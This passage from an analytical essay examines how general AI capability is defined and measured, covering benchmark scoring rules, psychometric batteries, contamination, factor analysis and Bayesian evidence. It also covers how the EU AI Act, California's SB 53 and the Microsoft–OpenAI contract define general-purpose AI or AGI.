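The new score makes the gap in memory much more obvious, but the exact numbers depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, not 16%. In Fourati's simulation, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but increase the geometric mean to roughly 55%.

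The result also depends on how finely the list divides each ability, since every extra division is another chance to score zero. GPT-5 gets 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati combines those parts with a geometric mean, the score drops to nearly zero. By that rule, a person who understood every word but was tone-deaf and had no sense of rhythm would also score close to zero for hearing.

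As support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

Severe amnesia gives a more basic reason to doubt the strictest rules. Some people with it can't form lasting new memories but still reason and talk normally. They need a lot of help and can't do most jobs, yet we don't usually say they have lost their general intelligence. Scoring them by their weakest ability would put them near zero, while the arithmetic mean would barely drop, even though the disability affects nearly everything they do. Neither score describes them well, which is a good argument for reporting the abilities separately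 and treating any total as a rough summary.

### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes that approach. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties and produces a "cognitive profile" of a system's strengths and weaknesses. The accompanying blog post of the same name (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists the faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Generation means producing outputs such as text, speech and actions, so it covers part of what essays and spoken dialogue require. Executive functions include planning and holding back a tempting but wrong response.

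The list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' on perception, memory and reasoning. But it treats attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, while the earlier definition mostly spreads them across other abilities or leaves them out. It does not treat mathematics, general knowledge or speed as separate faculties, though together they are worth 30 points in the earlier definition.

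The two approaches also use different human baselines. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. Burnell and Kelly propose giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and locating each system within the range of their results. The 2024 levels, which share an author with this framework (Shane Legg), used only adults who have the relevant skill. A representative sample suits basic abilities like attention, because nearly everyone has them. It would set a very low standard for code or translation, which most adults can't do at all.

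The tests are the least developed part of the framework. The protocol calls for questions that developers have never seen, to prevent contamination. When the framework came out in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for evaluations of the five faculties, out of ten, with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Whether psychology fixes the informal list

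A battery based on psychology fixes some of the faults of an informal list. Psychologists developed its categories by studying people, long before anyone could have chosen them to suit a language model. The categories also cover abilities that informal lists tend to omit. This matters because GPT-5 could write, code, translate and transcribe, yet it scored zero on a memory ability that nearly every adult has.

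Drawing the list from psychology still requires judgement. Burden and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but Burden's team dropped memory while Hendrycks's team gave it three of its ten categories. Google DeepMind's researchers drew on psychology and neuroscience more broadly and arrived at a third list. All three lists are reasonable, but a model could look balanced on one and very uneven on another. Burden and colleagues also note that some psychologists think Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory relies too much on factor analysis and neglects creativity, practical problem solving and emotional intelligence.

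The theory may also omit abilities that matter for AI, because it relies on factor analysis, which works from differences between people and so cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, researchers would have no reason to test whether adults remember that they are in the middle of a conversation. A machine might lack such an ability, and a battery of tests designed for people might not reveal the gap.

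Finally, a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as it does in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. It works as a test of reasoning because almost everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored below most people when given the pictures, but 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text, which put them above most people. The low scores on the pictures therefore probably reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. Morris and colleagues had warned more generally that researchers should check whether psychological tests are valid for AI before using them in a benchmark.

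## Whether passing the list shows general capability

If a system passes every task on the list, with a fair pass mark and a sensible rule for combining the results, we know that it can write essays, code, translate, transcribe and hold a conversation. Calling it generally capable also implies that it would do well at tasks nobody tested, which may not be true.

### The 2023 argument from instructability

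Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models had achieved general intelligence in five respects. The models deal with any topic that people have written about online and do a wide variety of tasks. The popular ones work with images as well as text, and some also process audio, video or signals from a robot. They converse in dozens of languages and can translate between two languages even if the training text contains no translations between them. Finally, they have "instructability", meaning that they will attempt a new task if a user describes it or shows a few examples.

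Instructability carries most of the argument. A developer could extend the other four by adding training data, one topic or language at a time, and the result would still be narrow by the essay's own standard, because the developer would have foreseen all of it. One of the essay's examples of a new task is finding "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. "Love" and "hate" qualify, but "hot" and "cold" don't. It is unlikely that anyone had trained a model on this before the essay appeared, so a correct answer would have shown that the model could apply a definition it had just met. (The essay has been online since 2023, so the example is less useful now.)

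Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later computers were faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the important property of being programmable for any kind of calculation. This comparison explains why the models' errors don't much trouble Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. However, ENIAC's design guaranteed that it would carry out any program people gave it, within the limits of its memory. A language model will attempt almost any task a user describes, but with no guarantee of success, so only testing can show how often it succeeds.

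### The 2026 argument from behaviour

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for judging AI by its output. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous quotes their view that no single test is decisive but evidence from behaviour accumulates, for machines as for people. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. If general intelligence explains a pattern of behaviour better than anything else does, the behaviour is evidence for it.

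Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they consider.

| Tier | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

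Chen and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, which very few people reach.

Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfect knowledge or mastery of every field, because no person has either. This seems right as a standard, but it doesn't follow that the same evidence should convince us about both people and machines. When a stranger solves a hard physics problem, we can already assume that they can learn a card game, remember yesterday and find their way home, because nearly all human adults can. With a machine, we have to test for each of these abilities. Chen and colleagues are correct that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, but our background knowledge about people largely justifies doing so.

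Some philosophers think the definition shifts during the argument. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that the argument begins with the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then treats critics as biased when they bring up tasks that involve movement. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. That is true, but Hawking grew up with a healthy body, so his case doesn't show that a system could acquire ordinary practical understanding without one.

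*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. If that is right, asking which abilities a system has is more useful than asking whether it is intelligent.

### Wide use and the failures of 2023

In their reply to the *Noema* essay, Marcus and Davis argue that wide use is not intelligence. They point out that neither graphics chips nor the World Wide Web is an AGI, though both gained new uses. Engineers developed the chips for video games and similar uses, and people now also use them to train AI and mine cryptocurrency. Scientists developed the Web to share papers, and it became a place to shop. This is a good answer to an argument from usefulness alone, but a weaker one to the argument from instructability, because somebody had to write new software for each new use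 of the chips, whereas a user can give a language model a new job in one sentence.

Another objection to calling language models AGI is that practitioners still used other methods for robotics, game playing and planning. But people have general intelligence and still use calculators. A specialised tool is often cheaper or more reliable, as some narrow systems still are for transcription.

Their examples of failure need updating. A system that can prove research-level theorems is very unlikely to fail at five-digit multiplication, and current models can also write a short program to do the calculation. Models still make things up, as the tests of cited research reports showed in 2026. There is less recent evidence on whether they reliably follow the rules of chess or reason about family relationships.

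How the failures went away also matters. If developers fixed arithmetic errors by training models on a lot of arithmetic, the models may have improved at little else. Critics who publish lists of failures may be telling developers what to train next. If the failures disappeared because the models had improved broadly, that would be much better evidence of generality. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, because companies seldom disclose their training data.

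### A lookup table that passes every test

The philosopher Ned Block described in 1981 a machine that could pass a typed conversation test without any intelligence, and Tim Maudlin raised the same objection on Daily Nous to the *Nature* article. The machine is a lookup table. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply for every conversation that could occur up to some length, and the machine finds the right entry. It could discuss any subject, but Maudlin says only the programmers would be intelligent.

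Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The table would need an entry for every string that made sense, and a real conversation is much longer than 20 words.

Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because, however large it had to be, it would still show that good answers don't by definition amount to intelligence. That seems correct, and it defeats any attempt to define intelligence as passing a typed test. He adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and be far smaller than the table. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

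The size of the lookup table does matter when we treat the test as evidence. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers can store only a tiny fraction of the table, so it must produce most of its replies some other way. This rules out a complete lookup table as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model's actual method is intelligent.

The objection also applies much more to intelligence than to capability. A company that owned the table could use it to answer customers, write essays and translate documents, and would have no reason to care how it worked. The table would be extremely general, judged by the range of tasks it could do.

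Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that understanding is the only explanation we have for intelligent behaviour in people. For language models we have another, because engineers built them to predict text, and he argues that this mechanism is enough to account for what they do.

This argument would wrongly imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained behaviour in terms of brain cells. GPT-2 and today's models also all learned to predict text, so that description doesn't explain why GPT-2 could barely translate and the later models can. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* piece, as saying that we don't understand why the systems succeeded.

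### Test questions in the training data

A model may contain a small lookup table without anybody intending it, because it can memorise a benchmark's questions and answers if they appear in the training text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. Changing the names doesn't change the arithmetic, so a model that had learned the method should score about the same.

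Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that contamination can occur even when developers act in good faith, because people copy benchmark questions to other websites and the copies end up in later training text. Years of competition on one benchmark also favour methods that happen to suit it, so scores can rise faster than the underlying ability even if no model has seen the questions. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a likely example, since scores fell significantly when researchers tested models on newly written problems of the same kind.

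The usual precautions are to keep some questions secret, generate new ones regularly, or put a unique string of characters in the file so that developers can find and remove it. The string only works if developers search for it.

If a model has memorised the answers to a translation test, passing doesn't show that it can translate. If its developers instead trained it on millions of other translations, it can translate, but we learn little from the pass about tasks they didn't train it for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede this about professional exams, and Marcus and Davis add that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on.

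Defenders can reply that some successes can't come from stored answers. No training text contained a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because nobody had found one. Critics often respond that models only interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen, and cannot go beyond them. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* answers that the distinction doesn't hold for data as varied as language. A new sentence can differ from every earlier one in so many ways that nearly everything a model does with new input counts as going beyond its examples. A more useful question is how different a task can be from the training data before performance drops, and the answer probably varies a lot between fields.

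### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a short exam can show so much about what a person understands. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions such that nobody with a misunderstanding will answer all of them correctly. The paper calls such a set a keystone.

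In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every possible example into correct and incorrect. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *K* is a keystone if:

whenever *h* is in *H* and *h(x) = c(x)* for every *x* in *K*, then *h = c*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. A model might have an interpretation that no person has ever held, one that gives the right answer to every question in *K* but wrong answers elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. The exam score would still predict how the model does on more questions of the same kind, but not how well it applies the concept.

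They tested this with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they then had to use the concept:

- When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, their failure rate was 55% on a scale where guessing scores 100%. This means that a little over a quarter of their answers were wrong.
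- When they had to produce an example, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit, they also failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, wrote one that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

These results clearly show that those models have a gap between defining a concept and applying it. It is less certain that people have no similar gap. Teachers often meet students who can recite a definition but not use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argued that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they supported this with examples of the mistakes rather than measured human scores. They also checked whether a longer exam would help, and found that models that had defined a concept and applied it correctly several times were only modestly more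 reliable on further questions.

They also tried an automatic method, in which a model makes up questions, answers them and grades its own answers. The failure rate was 62% on the same kind of scale, but this includes cases where the answer was right and the grading was wrong. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer.

The seven models all date from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the only one that reasoned at length before answering, did no better overall than the others, but it was an early model of that type. Current models may well have a much smaller gap. Whatever the failure rates, anyone who interprets a model's exam result as they would a person's needs evidence that the model has no misunderstandings that the exam would miss.

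### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed how 445 language-model benchmarks dealt with it. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow down 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts then assessed the benchmarks.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
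|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases, meaning that the term had several competing definitions or no clear one. Questions reused from human exams or earlier benchmarks appeared in 38.2% of the benchmarks. Reusing questions increases the risk of contamination and can also bring in features that made sense only for the original test. A mathematics exam taken without calculators, for instance, has numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

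The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024. It leaves out audio benchmarks and benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The experts also relied on judgement, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the 16% would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be reassuring.

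This problem affects translation and transcription less than "reasoning", because the task is nearly the same as the thing being measured. It returns when someone treats a good translation score as a sign of general ability. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K a broadly valid test of school mathematics problems, but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. Checklists usually come with no argument for the much larger step from five tasks to general capability.

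### A bundle of parts behind one interface

Ten single-purpose programs behind one menu could pass a ten-item list and fail at everything else. Modern AI products are more integrated than that, but they do combine parts. A commenter on Leiter Reports explains that developers used to build image-reading models by attaching an existing vision system to a language model with a thin connecting layer. These models could describe a picture in general terms but couldn't count the cats in the background.

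Such joins suggest that jobs needing several abilities at once would be a better test than a longer list. For example, a caller might report a software fault in Polish and want someone to find the bug and explain the repair in Polish. Ten separate programs can do ten tasks, but there are 90 ways to run one of them after another, and somebody would have to connect each useful pair. *τ-Voice* tested voice systems this way with simulated customer-service calls, and they did much worse than their separate skills would suggest.

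Another commenter asks what people are referring to when they call a language model intelligent. It could be GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or the whole chain of electrical events in the data centre, and he thinks marketers have chosen the answer for us. This is a real puzzle about minds, but to claim that a system passed the list, we only need to specify what the system includes, such as the model, its tools and its instructions, and limit the claim to that system.

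Using separate tools doesn't by itself count against generality, since people use tools too and the human brain has specialised regions. Much of the general ability lies in the model if it selects the right tool for a newly described task, uses it sensibly and detects when the tool gives a silly answer, but the ability is mostly the developers' if they wrote a rule for each kind of request. Testers can distinguish these cases by including requests that the developers are unlikely to have planned for.

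### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the differences between their scores. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. If models also had a strong general factor, passing a few tasks would be good evidence of how well a model would do on the rest.

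*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found such a factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested newer models. The studies calculate the share somewhat differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

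| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a wider collection of benchmarks, the figure is about half.

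A common factor can arise without any common ability, so these numbers support generality less strongly than they appear to. Suppose 50 companies each sell a bundle of ten unrelated programs, and the richer companies buy better versions of all ten. Bundles that translate well will also transcribe well and play good chess, and a single factor, the companies' budgets, will explain most of the differences between them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) cautions that the analogy with human testing is "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

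Model size plays a similar role to the budgets. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a stand-in for size. Release date matters too, since newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share of the variation that one factor explained fell from 90% to 77%. So something besides release date makes the scores rise and fall together, but it could still be size, money or developers all training on much the same web text.

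Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want all of them.

A second, much weaker pattern in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did relatively well at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. That matched the priorities of their developer, Anthropic, and suggests that improvement in one area did not automatically spread to the others. Zhu's results also suggest more than one ability, because three factors predicted scores on a benchmark Zhu had left out better than one factor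 did, though the gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods. Krakauer found that the general factor was weaker among models released since September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared, but that group had only four models.

The common factor is useful for prediction even if nobody knows its cause. Epoch AI reports a typical correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Someone who knows how well a new model codes can guess fairly well how it will do at mathematics, as long as developers keep training for both. The guess is much less reliable for a kind of task that developers have ignored. Factor analysis also can't reveal an ability that all models lack, just as it can't reveal one that all people lack. If no model could form lasting memories, the general factor would look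 as strong as ever.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, to see whether the scores still follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

### What five passes are worth

A simple calculation shows how much these objections matter. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a new system is general, in the sense that it would handle most tasks outside the list. Suppose also that a general system has a 90% chance of passing any one item and a non-general system has a 30% chance, so that a general system is three times as likely to pass. Bayes' rule says how to update:

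odds after the test = odds before the test × 3ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of independent items the system passes. The odds start at 1 to 99. Five independent passes multiply them by 3⁵, or 243, giving odds of 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%.

Now suppose that all five items depend on one shared skill, such as handling text fluently, so that any system that passes one will pass them all. Four of the passes add no evidence, so the odds rise only to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. The table includes the cases in between.

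| Independent skills behind the five items | Chance that the system is general |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Because the listed tasks overlap, passing all of them is probably stronger evidence of general capability than passing one, but weaker than passing the same number of unrelated tasks. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a system that is not general would pass several of them together.

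Training to the test can weaken the evidence as much as overlap does. If developers have prepared for each item so well that a non-general system passes 80% of the time, a general system is only 1.125 times as likely to pass. Even five independent passes would then raise the probability that the system is general from 1% to only 1.8%. Choosing the items after seeing the results has a similar effect, because both general and non-general systems will then appear to pass.

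The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that the system is general. Someone who starts at 20% instead of 1% ends at 98% after five independent passes, or at 43% if the items all depend on one skill. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system is general. With people, we start close to 100%, so one good conversation is usually enough to convince us.

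A failure can outweigh several passes. With the original numbers, a general system fails an item 10% of the time and a non-general one 70% of the time, so each failure divides the odds that a system is general by seven. Four independent passes and one failure leave about a 10% chance that the system is general, compared with 71% after five passes. This result depends on general systems rarely failing an item. If they can have large gaps, as people with severe amnesia do, a failure is much weaker evidence against generality.

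## Task lists in law and contracts

A regulator or judge usually has to give a yes or no answer on whether a system is general, while a researcher who is unsure can report a probability. Companies gain or lose money depending on the answer, so they have a reason to dispute the definition's wording. European lawmakers started with a list of tasks and later abandoned it.

### The list in the European drafts

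The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its intended purpose. For example, it classed software for choosing between job applicants as high-risk. This approach left unclear how to regulate systems with no particular purpose.

In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, suggested wording on general-purpose AI systems. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) described these systems as ones that can carry out "generally applicable functions". Its examples were translation, pattern detection, answering questions, recognising images or speech, and generating audio or video, and the list ended with "etc."

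The aim was to exempt these systems. Selling one would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The requirements would apply to whoever put the system to a specific use, such as a company that turned a question-answering system into a hiring tool.

In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council of the EU (2022) moved the list from an explanatory paragraph into the definition itself. The new text covered systems that the provider *intended* to perform the listed functions. By December, the Council also wanted some of the requirements for high-risk AI to apply to general-purpose systems. This gave companies that would have wanted the general-purpose label in 2021 a reason to avoid it.

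The list would have worked badly for either purpose. "Pattern detection" describes most machine learning, including spam filters and banks' fraud detectors. The drafts also didn't specify how many of the functions a system needed. If one was enough, SYSTRAN was a general-purpose system because it could translate. If it needed all of them, hardly any system available in 2022 would have qualified.

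The list also left out writing, summarising and coding, though language models could already do all three. A court could have added them under "etc.", but the list provided no principle for deciding what belonged. The definition also depended on the provider's intention, so a company could easily evade it by describing a very flexible model as a customer-service tool.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI *model* without listing tasks. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the company sells the model, but it excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

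Providers can no longer avoid the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI by describing a model narrowly, because the definition depends on what the model can do. The model must "competently" perform "a wide range" of tasks. But the definition doesn't list the tasks or specify how to measure performance, how well the model must perform, or how many tasks are enough. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, calls for a clear definition to give companies legal certainty. The European Commission (2025) quoted that recital when it asked the public how to apply the definition.

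### The Commission's test

Companies need to know whether the definition covers them, because providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a checklist outright. The Commission considers it "not feasible" to list precisely what such a model must be able to do, because the models and their uses vary so much. It uses an indicative test instead, under which a model should count as general-purpose if:

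- its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion pieces of text, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so it would have passed the threshold in 2020, though GPT-2 would have fallen far short.

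The threshold is low for a business. If a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²³ operations take about 70,000 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, they cost $140,000 to $210,000.

The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and research non-profits and weren't representative of the models the Act was meant to cover. It also considered benchmarks, but its AI Office thought them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final guidelines leave room for benchmarks later, and Burden and colleagues' scoring method is one way to use them.

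The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Some evidence supports the proxy, since the common factor behind benchmark scores seems to track model size. Its main advantage is that providers can estimate training compute fairly easily. The Commission added the second condition because it thinks that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

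The number of operations measures how much training a model had, but not what the training was for. In exceptional cases, the guidelines therefore treat a model that passes the test as not general-purpose because it lacks generality, or one that fails as general-purpose because it has it.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model only to transcribe speech. The model passes the test because a transcript is text, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose because the model can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. For the same reason, the Commission excludes a model that only reads text aloud and one that only generates songs, although it counts sung lyrics as speech.

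The exception gives the right result, but it relies on the same words that the test was supposed to make easier to apply. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" is still undefined. A transcription model is clearly narrow even without a definition, but other cases are less obvious.

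### A speech translator, a voice assistant and a coding model

Suppose a company trains a speech translator for 100 languages, again with 10²⁴ operations. The translator passes the indicative test because it generates speech. It can translate in 9,900 directions, which would be a very wide range if each direction counted as a separate task. The transcription example suggests that the Commission would treat them all as one narrow set of tasks and exclude the translator.

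The company might instead adapt a general language model, as most entrants in the 2025 translation comparison did. The original model is still general-purpose, and its developer still has the resulting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider itself only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most adaptations use far less compute than that.

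A voice assistant is harder to classify because it often contains several models, and Article 3(63) applies to each one separately. In the older chained design, the speech recogniser and synthesiser are narrow, while the language model between them is probably general-purpose. A bank that rents the language model for its telephone service does not become the model's provider. A single large model that takes in speech and replies directly is very likely general-purpose, since callers can ask it about almost anything. A model that can only set timers and report the weather would fall outside the definition, however much training it had.

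A large coding model passes the indicative test because the Commission counts code as text. The guidelines give no example of a coding model, so it is unclear whether coding counts as one task or many. A model that only completes the line a programmer is typing looks narrow, but one that reads a bug report in English, finds the bug, fixes it and explains the fix does several different things. If it can also run its own programs, it can analyse a survey or reconcile a company's accounts. Current coding models are therefore almost certainly general-purpose, even when their developers sell them only to programmers.

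### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

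No published decision appears to have depended on whether a model was general-purpose, and amendments to the Act don't seem to have changed the definition. In April, the presidency asked member governments for flexibility on five points in negotiations over a package of changes known as the AI omnibus. One was who should supervise a system built by the company that developed its general-purpose model. The definition was not among the five (Council of the EU, 2026).

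### California's definition

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the safety of the most powerful AI models, also defines generality without a task list. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament had proposed almost the same wording for the AI Act in 2023. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "frontier models", which are foundation models above a very high compute threshold.

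| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Can perform them competently | Can be adapted to them |
| Developer's design | Not part of the definition | Must aim for generality of output |
| Training operations | Over 10²³, as an indication | Over 10²⁶, as a requirement |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | Safety disclosures and incident reports |

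"Adaptable" is a lower standard than "capable of competently performing". A model that has had only its initial training may do few tasks well, but it could still satisfy the Californian wording. But requiring that a model be designed for generality brings back some of the French draft's problem with intention, because a developer could claim to have had a narrower goal.

These differences rarely matter, because California's compute threshold is a thousand times higher than the EU's. Almost any model that took 10²⁶ operations to train is obviously general, except perhaps a huge system for driving or weather forecasting. Narrow systems pass the European threshold much more often, so the EU has to rely much more on its vague wording. The laws also have different aims. California wants to regulate the few models that might cause catastrophic harm, while the EU wants information about every model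 that many other businesses may build on.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known contract that depended on a definition of AGI was between Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows it from 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for its research. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

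The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter used nearly the same words, but with "systems" in the plural. On a strict reading, the contract's definition would exclude a collection of separate programs, even if together they could do most jobs.

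The definition replaces a short list of tasks with the whole economy. This makes it much harder to tailor to a particular model, and it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. But it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose, with invented figures, that office work accounts for 45% of working hours and 60% of pay, and that AI outperforms people at all office work and nothing else. AI would then meet the definition if "most" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by hours.

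The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises further difficulties. The economic value of many jobs is hard to establish, and it may be impossible to show that a system outperforms people at a job until employers actually use it. Legal or ethical concerns can delay that use. The standard can also change as AI improves. Once software translates for almost nothing, customers spend less on translation, and the work that still needs people makes up more of the economy. The parties would need to agree on a date for valuing each kind of work.

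The contract avoided some of these problems by letting one side decide. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. Letting the board decide made the process simple, but OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

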